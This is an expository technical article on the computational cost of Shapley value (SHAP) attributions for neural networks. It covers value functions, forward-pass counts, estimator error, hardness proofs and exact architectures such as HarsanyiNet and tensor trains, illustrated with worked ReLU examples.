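# The computational cost of Shapley value attribution for neural networks, and how the values are approximated

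## What a Shapley attribution is and why it needs so many forward passes

A Shapley attribution divides a machine-learning model's output for one input among the features of that input. Each feature's share is a number, which can be negative. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953, in cooperative game theory, to split a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using it on model predictions, in 2010, though it became popular only after Lundberg and Lee published *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). That paper introduced the usual name for the attributions, SHAP values, and came with a free software library called SHAP.

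Computing exact Shapley values for a neural network requires the network's output for every subset of the features, with the remaining features hidden in some way. Each output takes at least one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). Every extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so ten features have about a thousand subsets and thirty have about a billion. If each pixel is a feature, an image has tens of thousands of features.

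### The formula

A player is one unit that receives credit, such as a table column, a text token, an image patch, or a superpixel (a connected region of an image treated as one unit). The number of players is d. A coalition S is a subset of players that keep their true values while the rest are masked, meaning replaced by substitute values. The value function v(S) is the network's output under that masking. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S without i is the change in output from adding i, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

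The Shapley value of player i is a weighted sum of its marginal contributions over all coalitions S that leave i out:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials in the Shapley formula give each coalition size, from 0 to d − 1, a total weight of 1/d, split equally among the coalitions of that size. The empty coalition therefore has as much weight as all the coalitions of size d/2 combined.

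The Shapley value of player i can also be computed as an average over orderings of the players. For each order, we start from the fully masked input, unmask the players one at a time, and record how much the output changes when player i is unmasked. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over all d! orders. The players ahead of i are exactly the coalition S in |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of the orders, because there are |S|! ways to arrange S and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the players after i. Dividing this count by d! gives the weight of S in the Shapley formula.

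Four axioms single out this rule, in the sense that no other rule satisfies all of them:

- Efficiency: the values sum to v(all players) − v(no players).
- Symmetry: two players with equal marginal contributions to every coalition receive equal values.
- Dummy: a player whose arrival never changes the output receives zero.
- Additivity: adding two games together adds their Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of conditions. They require a version of efficiency, a condition on missing features, and consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of which other features are present, that feature's attribution must not decrease.

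### One ReLU unit, worked by hand

A ReLU unit, the most common building block of a neural network, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For example, the network f = max(0, 2a + b − c) consists of one such unit. Suppose its input is (1, 1, 1) and a masked feature takes the value 0. The three features are the players, and they form eight coalitions.

| Coalition | none | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
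|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

There are six orders. In the order c, b, a, for instance, the output stays at 0 when c and then b enter, and rises to 2 when a enters.

| Order of entry | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| b, a, c | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
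| Average | 11/6 | 5/6 | −2/3 |

The averages sum to 2, which is v(abc) − v(none), as the efficiency property requires. The subset formula gives the same values. For a, the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 and the marginal contributions are 2, 2, 1 and 2, so the weighted sum is again 11/6.

Without the ReLU, the unit computes the plain sum 2a + b − c, whose Shapley values are the weights 2, 1 and −1. The ReLU changes the value of only one coalition, {c}, from −1 to 0, but this lowers the attributions of a and b by 1/6 each and raises that of c by 1/3. In every game, the value of each coalition enters each player's formula with a nonzero weight, which is positive if the player belongs to the coalition and negative if not. Someone who can only run the network therefore needs all 2^d evaluations to be certain of even one Shapley value.

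A single coalition rarely matters much when the number of players d is large, and sampling would not work otherwise. With 20 players, each coalition of size 10 has a weight of about one in 1.8 million in the formula for a player outside it.

### What stands in for a masked feature

A network needs a full input, so "the output with only a and b present" is undefined until someone chooses what to put in place of c. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) stress that a model becomes a game only through the choice of a value function. Three value functions are most common, and Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) define all three in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, using x for the input being explained.

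The baseline value function replaces the features outside S with their values in one fixed reference input z, so v(S) = f(x on S, z elsewhere). Computing v(S) exactly takes one forward pass per coalition. The worked example uses this function with z = (0, 0, 0). The Shapley values depend heavily on the choice of z. With z = (0, 0, 1), the feature c has the same value masked and unmasked, so it becomes a dummy, and the Shapley values become 3/2, 1/2 and 0. Chen and colleagues point out that, similarly, a pixel in an image that matches the baseline cannot receive any credit, however much it matters to the picture.

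The interventional value function averages over many references: v(S) = E[f(x on S, Z elsewhere)], where Z is drawn at random from the data, regardless of the values of the kept features. In practice, one takes B background samples, fills in the missing features from each in turn, and averages the B outputs, so each coalition requires B forward passes. By additivity, the resulting Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values over the background samples. Chen and colleagues, Jullum and colleagues, and many others call this function "marginal".

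The conditional value function also averages over the data, but only over inputs that match x on the features in the coalition S: v(S) = E[f(Z) given that Z agrees with x on S]. If a person's weight is in the coalition and body mass index is not, the substitute values for body mass index come from people of the same weight. This average is much harder to compute because exact matches are rare. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet. Hardly any row in a dataset has that exact height, and perhaps none matches on several features at once. People therefore approximate the average by fitting a model of the data's distribution or by training a second network to predict the first one's output from partial inputs. Chen and colleagues expect these approximations to be biased in general, and the bias is hard to measure because the true conditional expectations are unknown outside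 simple synthetic data.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then assumed independent features to compute them. Marzouk and colleagues note that the conditional and interventional functions are the same when features are independent. Real features seldom are, so most published SHAP values are interventional, even though the original definition was conditional.

Jullum and colleagues surveyed the available packages and found that almost all of them, SHAP included, compute only interventional values. According to SHAP's documentation, a masked feature takes the values it has in a background dataset that the user supplies, and a background of one all-zero row gives the baseline function. *Shapley Value Sampling* in Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, uses a baseline of zero by default. Jullum and colleagues wrote their own R package, shapr, to estimate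 conditional values. The Python library shapiq now also lists several conditional options alongside its baseline and interventional ones.

### Counting the forward passes

Exact enumeration evaluates 2^d coalitions, which takes 2^d × B forward passes with B background samples. A realistic value for B is 200, the default number of background rows in the R package kernelshap. The last column below assumes 1,000 forward passes a second, which is fast for a large network.

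| Players d | Example | Coalitions, 2^d | Forward passes, B = 200 | Time at 1,000 passes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | a small table of data | 16,384 | 3.3 million | 55 minutes |
| 20 | a short sentence | 1,048,576 | 210 million | 58 hours |
| 64 | an image cut into an 8 by 8 grid | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3.7 × 10^21 | 117 billion years |
| 196 | 16-pixel patches of a 224 by 224 image | 1.0 × 10^59 | 2.0 × 10^61 | 6 × 10^50 years |
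| 50,176 | the pixels of that image | 3.0 × 10^15,104 | 6.1 × 10^15,106 | 2 × 10^15,096 years |

The number of features, d, can be even larger than in the last row. By default, Captum treats every number in the input as a feature, and a colour image of this size has three numbers per pixel, so d would be 150,528.

Where does enumeration stop being practical? The people who maintain the software put the line somewhere between 7 and 15 players. The documentation for SHAP's exact method recommends it for fewer than about 15 features. Only features that differ from the background count towards that limit, since the others are dummies. The kernelshap package switches from exact to partly sampled computation above 8 features. Captum's advice is stricter still, fewer than 7, but for a reason of its own: its exact routine walks through every order instead of every coalition and so performs d × d!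 evaluations. For 7 players that comes to 35,280 evaluations, against 128 coalitions. (Captum's documentation acknowledges that 2^d would do.)

A patient user with a fast network and a single baseline could compute exact values for more players. At 1,000 coalitions a second, the roughly one million coalitions for d = 20 take about 17 minutes, which is feasible for one explanation, while d = 25 takes a little over nine hours. Exact computation becomes impractical past about 30 players, and faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more players in the same time.

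The count of 2^d assumes that we can only run the network, so it doesn't rule out a faster exact method that also reads the weights. For some models, such as linear ones, the exact values can be computed directly from the weights. Such a method is unlikely to exist for neural networks in general, because Marzouk and colleagues prove hardness results even for the baseline function, the simplest of the three.

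In practice, people choose how many coalitions, m, to evaluate for each explanation, which takes m × B forward passes. SHAP's implementation of KernelSHAP, which estimates the values by regression, sets m to 2d + 2,048 by default. That covers about an eighth of all coalitions for d = 14, about one in 500 for d = 20, and 2,440 out of about 10^59 for 196 patches. Captum samples 25 random orders by default, which takes about 4,900 evaluations for the same patches. Treating a group of features as one player reduces d but makes the explanation coarser.

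### How to measure the error of an estimate

An estimator that samples coalitions gives a different answer on each run. Write φ for the exact Shapley values, φ̂ for one run's estimate, and E for the average over runs. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, split the error in the standard statistical way:

mean squared error = variance + squared bias

E‖φ̂ − φ‖² = E‖φ̂ − E[φ̂]‖² + ‖E[φ̂] − φ‖²

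Variance measures how much the runs scatter around their own average. Bias is the distance from that average to the truth, and averaging more runs does not remove it. The double bars mean that squared errors are summed over the players, so dividing by d gives the average per player. An estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero at a given budget, and consistent if its estimate converges to the exact values as the budget grows.

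In the ReLU example, an estimator could pick one of the six orders at random and return that row of the table. It is unbiased, because the rows average to the exact values. Its variances are 5/36 for a, 5/36 for b and 8/36 for c, which sum to a mean squared error of 1/2. A cruder rule masks one feature at a time and returns how far the output falls from v(abc). It always returns 2, 1 and −1, so its variance is zero and its mean squared error equals its squared bias, 1/36 + 1/36 + 4/36 = 1/6.

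Masking one feature at a time and using a single random order both evaluate four coalitions, and at that budget masking has a third of the error, even though it is biased. But its error stays at 1/6 however long it runs, while averaging n random orders has an error of 1/(2n), which is lower from the fourth order on and keeps falling. Unbiasedness is therefore a weaker reason to choose an estimator when the budget is small, and consistency doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy at a particular budget. Users need to know the mean squared error at their own budget m.

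### Recovering the values of a game, and choosing the game

All of these error measures take v as given. They measure how well an estimator recovers the Shapley values of a particular game, not whether that game was a good choice. Chen and colleagues organise their survey of 24 algorithms around this distinction, separating how features are removed from how the sum is estimated. I think it is important to keep the two apart, because their errors are easy to confuse and only the estimation error shrinks with more computation.

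The interventional and conditional functions can give the same feature exact Shapley values of opposite sign. Suppose that a, b and c always agree in the data behind the ReLU unit, with half of the inputs at (0, 0, 0) and half at (1, 1, 1). Under the interventional function, with those two inputs as the background, the Shapley values of a, b and c are 11/12, 5/12 and −1/3. Under the conditional function, any one feature determines the other two, so every coalition except the empty one has the value 2, and each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. Both calculations use the same network, input and data, and both have a mean squared error of zero.

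Each answer makes sense for some purpose. The interventional value reflects the negative weight on c, which means that raising c alone can only lower the output. The conditional value reflects that somebody who learns only that c = 1 should now expect an output of 2 instead of 1. Jullum and colleagues favour conditional values because interventional ones depend on the network's behaviour at implausible inputs, such as (1, 0, 0) here, that were absent from its training data. However, conditional values can credit a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional values still gave that feature high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. They accept interventional values for understanding how the model computes and conditional values for understanding what information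 it depends on.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley attribution, and argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. The ReLU example supports this view, at least for strongly dependent features, because more computation would not remove the difference between −1/3 and +1/3.

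The two kinds of error are easiest to confuse when they involve the background set. According to its documentation, kernelshap's exact values are exact with respect to the selected background data. Chen and colleagues note that if those rows are a random sample of the data, the result is an unbiased estimate of what the full distribution would give, and more rows improve the estimate. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests summarising the background by clustering or using a single reference value. Going from 200 background rows to one reference cuts the number of forward passes per explanation by a factor of 200, but it also replaces the interventional game with a baseline game.

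## Proofs that exact Shapley values are hard to compute

Complexity theorists have shown that, if some widely held conjectures are true, no exact method can compute Shapley values quickly for every neural network, even if the method reads the network's weights to avoid evaluating all 2^d coalitions. Their proofs turn a problem that nobody expects to solve quickly, often one about a logical formula, into a network whose Shapley values would give the answer.

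### What NP-hard and #P-hard mean

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Complexity theorists treat algorithms that meet this standard as feasible and slower ones as infeasible. Enumerating all coalitions is infeasible because it takes longer than polynomial time.

Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem that seems infeasible. The task is to decide whether a logical formula, such as (a or b) and (not b or c), can be made true by assigning true or false to each variable. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but nobody knows how to find a satisfying assignment in polynomial time for every formula that has one.

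NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short, easily checked proof, such as an assignment that satisfies a formula. In coNP, every "no" has such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

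#P, pronounced "sharp P", is the class of counting versions of these problems, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since anyone who knows the count knows whether it is zero, and it can be much harder. For formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which join several "and" terms with "or", deciding satisfiability is trivial but counting the solutions is #P-hard.

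The difficulty of computing Shapley values is measured relative to the length of the input. If the input is a table of all 2^d coalition values, the Shapley formula takes polynomial time in the length of the table, because that length is already exponential in d. The computation can be hard when the game has a short description. For example, in a weighted majority game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise, so d + 1 numbers describe the whole game. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) cites Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), among others, for proofs that Shapley values can be #P-hard to compute. A neural network is also a short description of a large game, since its weights determine the values of all 2^d coalitions.

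### From Shapley values to counting

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves the central result for machine-learning models. When the features are independent, computing all the Shapley values of a model is exactly as hard as computing its expected output, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem gives one for the other. The paper uses the conditional value function, which is the same as the interventional one under independence.

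One direction takes only a few lines. With no players in the coalition, every feature is random, so v(no players) is the expected output E[f]. With all players in, v is f(x). By efficiency the Shapley values sum to f(x) − E[f], and therefore

E[f] = f(x) − (φ₁ + … + φ_d).

Given all the Shapley values, computing E[f] takes one more forward pass. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and f outputs 1 when the features satisfy some formula and 0 otherwise. Then E[f] is the fraction of the 2^d assignments that satisfy the formula, and multiplying it by 2^d gives the number of satisfying assignments.

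It remains to show that a network can compute such an f without being much larger than the formula. ReLU units do this easily. For (a or b) and (not b or c), take

f(a, b, c) = max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) − max(0, b − c)).

The inner unit max(0, 1 − a − b) outputs 1 if a and b are both 0, which makes the first clause fail, and outputs 0 otherwise. The other inner unit does the same for the second clause, which fails only when b = 1 and c = 0. The outer unit outputs 1 if no clause fails. A formula with any number of clauses needs one inner unit per clause and one outer unit.

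Four of the eight inputs satisfy this formula: (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). For the input (1, 1, 1), the value of a coalition is the fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula among those whose coalition features all equal 1.

| Coalition | none | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are 1/8 for a, 0 for b and 3/8 for c. They sum to 1/2, so E[f] = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and 8 × 1/2 gives the count of 4. A polynomial-time algorithm for the exact Shapley values of ReLU networks would therefore let us count the solutions of any formula of this kind in polynomial time, and this counting problem is #P-hard.

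Recovering the exact count requires very precise values. With 50 variables, one more satisfying assignment changes the sum by 2^−50, or about 10^−15. Estimates accurate to two decimal places give almost no information about the exact count, so the argument doesn't show that such estimates are hard to obtain.

### The other direction, and the models it makes easy

The converse is more surprising, because a Shapley value involves exponentially many conditional expectations and the theorem gets by with a small number of ordinary ones. Van den Broeck and colleagues do it by shifting the input distribution. For binary features, suppose feature j equals 1 with probability p_j, and the input to be explained is all ones. Choose a number z > 0 and change each probability to (p_j + z)/(1 + z). This is the same as fixing each feature at 1 with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise drawing it as before.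 The features that happen to be fixed form a random coalition, so the expected output under the shifted distribution, E_z[f], is a weighted average of all the coalition values:

(1 + z)^d E_z[f] = V₀ + V₁z + V₂z² + … + V_d z^d,

where V_k is the sum of v over the coalitions of size k.

In the example, z = 1 makes each feature equal to 1 with probability 3/4. The expected output is then 3/4, and 2³ × 3/4 = 6, which is the sum of the eight values in the table. Repeating this for d + 1 different values of z gives d + 1 linear equations, which determine V₀ to V_d. To compute one player's Shapley value, we solve for these sums once with that player's feature set to 1 and once with it set to 0, then combine them using the usual factorial weights. The number of expectations needed grows only linearly with the number of players.

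So when features are independent, exact Shapley values are easy to compute for every model whose expected output is easy to compute. For linear regression, we get the expected output by plugging in the mean of each feature. For a decision tree, we multiply each leaf's value by the probability of reaching that leaf and add up the results. For a sum of trees, we add up the expected outputs of the individual trees.

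Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for the probability that logistic regression produces by passing a weighted sum through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−t). Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the model's expected output is #P-hard even for uniform binary features. The result extends to sigmoid networks, since a logistic regression is a network with a single sigmoid unit. Shapley values for the weighted sum alone are easy to compute because it is linear.

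The ReLU construction above has only one hidden layer, so exact Shapley values are hard to compute even for shallow ReLU networks. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) finds something similar for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are restricted to −1 and +1. Interventional values remain hard to compute for these networks when the number of layers is fixed, but take only polynomial time when the number of neurons per layer is bounded. This fits the ReLU construction, which adds a hidden unit for every clause but no layers.

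### Baseline values need a different proof

The counting argument does not work for baseline values. They sum to f(x) − f(z), where z is the reference input, and this sum takes only two forward passes to compute and contains no information about other inputs. The argument also fails for interventional values computed from a background of B rows, because their sum takes only B + 1 passes. Most of the SHAP values people compute are one of these two kinds.

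Individual values can still be hard when their sum is easy. Marzouk and colleagues show this for classifiers that take a majority vote among decision trees, and their idea also works for the ReLU network. Add a fourth feature s that acts as a switch:

f(a, b, c, s) = max(0, s − max(0, 1 − a − b) − max(0, b − c)).

The network outputs 0 when s = 0 and evaluates the formula as before when s = 1. If the input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, each coalition of a, b and c corresponds to one assignment, in which the members are true and the rest are false. The marginal contribution of s to that coalition is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.

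The Shapley value of s is therefore a weighted count of the satisfying assignments, with weights that depend on how many variables are true. Here the coalitions {a}, {a, c} and {b, c} contribute 1/12 each and {a, b, c} contributes 1/4, for a total of 1/2. If a formula is unsatisfiable, the value is 0. Deciding whether a single baseline Shapley value is positive therefore determines whether the formula is satisfiable, so the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks. In the tree version, each clause gets one tree that outputs 1 when both the clause and the switch are true. If there are k clauses, k − 1 other trees always output 0, so the ensemble reaches a majority only when every clause is true.

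For sigmoid networks and for recurrent ReLU networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, Marzouk and colleagues start from weighted majority games instead. If three players have 3, 3 and 1 votes and the quota is 5, the third player is a dummy, because its vote never decides the outcome. Deciding whether a given player is a dummy is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in coNP. Adding a player never lowers a coalition's value in these games, so a dummy's Shapley value is zero and every other player's is positive. The proof constructs a network that reproduces the game. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a sigmoid network only approximates the game, and the test is whether the Shapley value exceeds a small threshold instead of zero.

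### Which combinations are hard

Marzouk and colleagues set out what is known for each combination of model, value function and input distribution. They consider three kinds of distribution: independent features; the empirical distribution, which gives each row of a dataset equal probability; and hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes step by step and generates the features. Hidden Markov models include the other two as special cases.

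| Value function | Input distribution | Decision trees, regression tree ensembles, linear regression | Sigmoid networks | Recurrent ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one reference input | polynomial | not polynomial unless P = coNP | coNP-hard |
| Interventional | independent | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Interventional | empirical | polynomial | not polynomial unless P = coNP | coNP-hard |
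| Interventional | hidden Markov | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Conditional | independent | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Conditional | empirical | NP-hard | no entry | no entry |
| Conditional | hidden Markov | #P-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for sigmoid networks with independent features, which is a stronger result than the table gives. They also cover sigmoid networks under the conditional value function with empirical data, where the table has no entry. The table has no column for ordinary feed-forward ReLU networks, but the formula construction shows that interventional values are hard to compute for them, and the switch construction shows the same for baseline values. The tables and constructions all use features with finitely many values. Marzouk and colleagues say that their hardness results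 for networks also hold for continuous inputs.

For trees and linear models, whether exact Shapley values are feasible to compute depends on the value function. Conditional values become hard to compute as soon as the features are dependent, even for a trivial model. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for a function that returns one of its inputs, when that input influences all the others and they are otherwise independent. With an empirical distribution, computing conditional values is #P-hard, although the model's expected output can be computed in a single pass through the data. Van den Broeck and colleagues also conclude that TreeSHAP, the SHAP library's fast algorithm for trees, cannot be modified to return exact conditional values in polynomial time unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

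For neural networks, changing the value function doesn't help, since even baseline values are hard.

### When even an approximation is hard

Most users don't need exact Shapley values, so the difficulty of computing them would matter little if a fast algorithm could always get within, say, ten per cent. Arenas and colleagues rule out such an algorithm for a very simple class of models, in the following sense.

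The models are formulas in DNF in which each "and" term contains at most two variables and no variable is negated, for example (a and b) or (b and c) or d. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Let φ be the exact Shapley value of one feature, and let A be the output of a randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The theorem concerns the guarantee

Pr( |A − φ| ≤ ε|φ| ) ≥ 3/4,

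which says that at least three times out of four, the error is no more than a fraction ε of the true value. For every ε between 0 and 1, no algorithm achieves this for all the formulas in the class unless NP = RP. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve with no false "yes" and at most a limited chance of missing a true one. Most researchers believe that RP is smaller than NP.

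The theorem rules out approximation even with ε = 0.99, which would allow errors of 99 per cent. It also applies to ReLU networks, because a unit max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − max(0, 1 − sum) computes the "or" of such terms. Shapley values are harder to approximate than the number of satisfying assignments of a DNF formula, which they encode. Counting those assignments exactly is also #P-hard, but Arenas and colleagues point to a 1989 algorithm that approximates the count to any chosen relative error in polynomial time.

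An easier version of the proof, for general DNF formulas, shows that the problem is hard partly because a relative guarantee allows no error when the true value is 0. The proof uses the formula "F or x", where F is a DNF formula and x is a new variable, at an input with x = 1. Once x is known to be true, the output is certainly 1, so the marginal contribution of x to a coalition is 1 minus the coalition's value. The Shapley value of x is therefore 0 if F is true under every assignment, and positive otherwise. An algorithm with a relative guarantee would return 0 exactly when F is always true, and deciding whether a DNF formula is always true is coNP-complete.

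That shortcut requires negation, because a formula without it, such as (a and b) or (b and c), is false when every variable is false. For formulas without negation, Arenas and colleagues start from a graph and its cliques, which are sets of nodes that are all connected to one another. They write a formula with a term "a and b" for each pair of unconnected nodes a and b, so that the formula is false exactly when the true variables form a clique. The Shapley value of an extra variable x, again joined by "or", is then a weighted count of cliques. It is NP-hard to tell a graph with a clique of m nodes from a graph whose cliques all have at most m/3 nodes. They then replace every node with many connected copies, which widens the gap between the two cases until even a poor relative approximation of the Shapley value could separate them.

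The Shapley values in this proof are very small. For a graph of 30 nodes with 900 copies of each and m = 15, the bounds in the proof imply that the Shapley value of x is above 10^−4,069 if the largest clique has 15 nodes, and a similar calculation shows that it is below 10^−4,000. If no clique has more than 5 nodes, the value is below 10^−5,409. An algorithm with a relative guarantee must distinguish these two cases.

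Additive error, by contrast, requires only that |A − φ| ≤ δ for some fixed δ, such as 0.01, however small φ is. An algorithm that returned 0 for both graphs would meet this standard. Sampling achieves additive accuracy in polynomial time for models with outputs between 0 and 1, because each marginal contribution then lies between −1 and 1, and the number of samples needed for one player depends on δ and the permitted failure rate, not on the number of coalitions. But the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so detecting a value of 10^−4,069 this way would take more than 10^8,000 samples. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns values so small that an algorithm can ignore them and still meet an additive guarantee.

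Feature b in the three-variable formula has a Shapley value of exactly 0, even though it isn't a dummy, because it raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others. An estimate of 0.003 for b is very accurate by the additive standard but fails every relative standard. Additive accuracy is enough to identify the features that matter a great deal. It can be useless for a network whose output depends slightly on each of thousands of features, because every true value may be smaller than δ.

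People often want only a ranking of the features, but that is also hard to compute in the worst case. Arenas and colleagues show that for DNF formulas without negation and with at most three variables per term, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can reliably decide which of two features has the larger Shapley value, again unless NP = RP. The difficulty lies in near-ties, because sampling can still order two features whose values differ by more than its error.

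### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

A hardness theorem means that no fast algorithm works for every network in a class. The networks in these proofs encode formulas, graphs and voting games chosen to make the problem hard, whereas trained networks come from fitting data. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet software solves many industrial formulas with more than a million variables. The theorems don't rule out that exact Shapley values could similarly be computed quickly for many trained networks.

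Van den Broeck and colleagues prove the equivalence between Shapley values and expected outputs for each function separately, so we can ask whether exact values are hard to compute for a particular trained network. If the features are independent, the values can be computed efficiently when the network's expected output can be computed efficiently under each of the shifted distributions. Some restricted kinds of network allow this. A network that fits its data well may or may not have such a structure.

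Some of the proofs depend on large weights. Voting games are hard only when the votes have many digits, so that the number of possible totals grows exponentially. For a single unit with small whole-number weights, we can go through the features one at a time and keep a table of how many subsets produce each total. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of features times the range of totals, so rounding the weights to 8 bits makes a single unit much easier. Rounding doesn't make larger networks easy in general, because the construction for satisfiability uses only weights of 1 and −1.

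The theorems also describe only how the running time grows as the number of players d increases without limit, not how long the computation takes for any particular d. P ≠ NP implies only that this growth is faster than every polynomial. An algorithm that took 1.1^d steps would be compatible with that conjecture and would need only about 450 steps for 64 players, though nobody has such an algorithm for general networks. The figure of 117 billion years for an 8 by 8 grid of image patches is the time enumeration would take, and no theorem here implies that every exact method must take that long.

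## Methods that use the network's internal structure

Methods that use the network's weights can sometimes avoid evaluating every coalition. HarsanyiNet and tensor trains have exact Shapley values that are quick to compute, but they have to be used in place of ordinary networks. VeriSHAP computes guaranteed bounds on the Shapley values of ordinary networks, but so far only for small ones. DeepSHAP and DASP are faster and work on larger networks, but their errors do not shrink with more computation.

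### Building the interactions into the network

Every game is a sum of interactions, one for each coalition. The interaction I(S) is what remains of v(S) after subtracting v(no players) and the interactions of all smaller coalitions inside S. In the ReLU example, v(ac) is 1, a alone contributes 2, and c alone contributes 0, so I(ac) = 1 − 2 − 0 = −1.

| Coalition | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
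|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1963 that the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members. Player a therefore gets 2 from its own interaction, loses 1/2 from ac and gains 1/3 from abc, for a total of 11/6, as before.

For someone who can only run the network, finding all the interactions takes 2^d evaluations, so this formula saves nothing by itself. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, get around this by designing a network in which each hidden unit computes a single interaction. A unit u responds only to a set of players R_u, called its receptive field, and it outputs 0 if any player in that set is masked. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in all layers. If z_u is the output of unit u and w_u is its weight, the Shapley value of player i is

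φᵢ = Σ w_u z_u / |R_u|, summed over the units whose receptive field contains i.

One forward pass gives every z_u, and computing the Shapley values from them takes only a small amount of arithmetic. Five such units can reproduce the ReLU example on all eight coalitions. They respond to a (weight 2), b (weight 1), a and c together (weight −1), b and c together (weight −1), and all three players together (weight 1).

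The network enforces this behaviour with an "and" step in each layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of some units in the previous layer, called its children, and the "and" step sets the result to 0 if any child is 0. A masked player enters the network as 0, so every unit that depends on that player is also 0. Training determines each unit's children along with its weights.

The main limitation is that the formula gives Shapley values only for a HarsanyiNet, not for other networks that have already been trained. The reference input is also fixed at zero. For images, the players are locations in a feature map rather than pixels. An ordinary convolutional layer produces this map from the image, so each location mixes information from neighbouring pixels.

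A HarsanyiNet can also represent only as many interactions as it has units, out of a possible 2^d. Chen, Lou and colleagues argue that this is enough, because in the ordinary trained networks they examined, only a few interactions were large and most were close to zero. Their HarsanyiNets reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits and 89.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks had passed 95 per cent on CIFAR-10 several years earlier, so the restriction probably reduces accuracy on images somewhat.

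An earlier design, the ShapNets of Wang and colleagues (2021), sacrifices more accuracy to give exact values. The shallow version allows interactions among only a few players, four in Wang and colleagues' setting, and reached 20.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 in the same comparison. The deep version reached 73.5 per cent but does not give exact values. On three tabular datasets with 8 to 12 features, all three designs were within three percentage points of one another. Chen, Lou and colleagues also compared HarsanyiNet's values with those found by enumeration, using 12 randomly chosen players for images, and found differences of about 10^−7, which they attributed to rounding.

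### Tensor trains and narrow binarized networks

A tensor train computes its output by multiplying a chain of small matrices, one per feature, where each feature's value determines the entries of its matrix. The ReLU example, for inputs of 0 and 1, can take this form:

f(a, b, c) = (1, a) · M(b) · (1, c)ᵀ, where M(b) has the rows (b, −b) and (2, b − 1).

The chain makes it easy to sum the values of coalitions by size. Each player contributes the matrix for its masked value plus t times the matrix for its true value. Multiplying these sums along the chain and expanding the product gives one term per coalition, in which the power of t is the coalition's size. In the example, the product is 3t + 4t² + 2t³, so the coalitions of one, two and three players have total values of 3, 4 and 2.

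Finding the Shapley value of a takes two runs of this computation, one with a always kept, which gives 2 + 4t + 2t², and one with a always masked, which gives t. The difference is 2 + 3t + 2t², in which the coefficient of each power of t is the sum of a's marginal contributions to coalitions of that size. Multiplying the coefficients by the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding the results gives 11/6. The number of matrix multiplications grows only in proportion to d.

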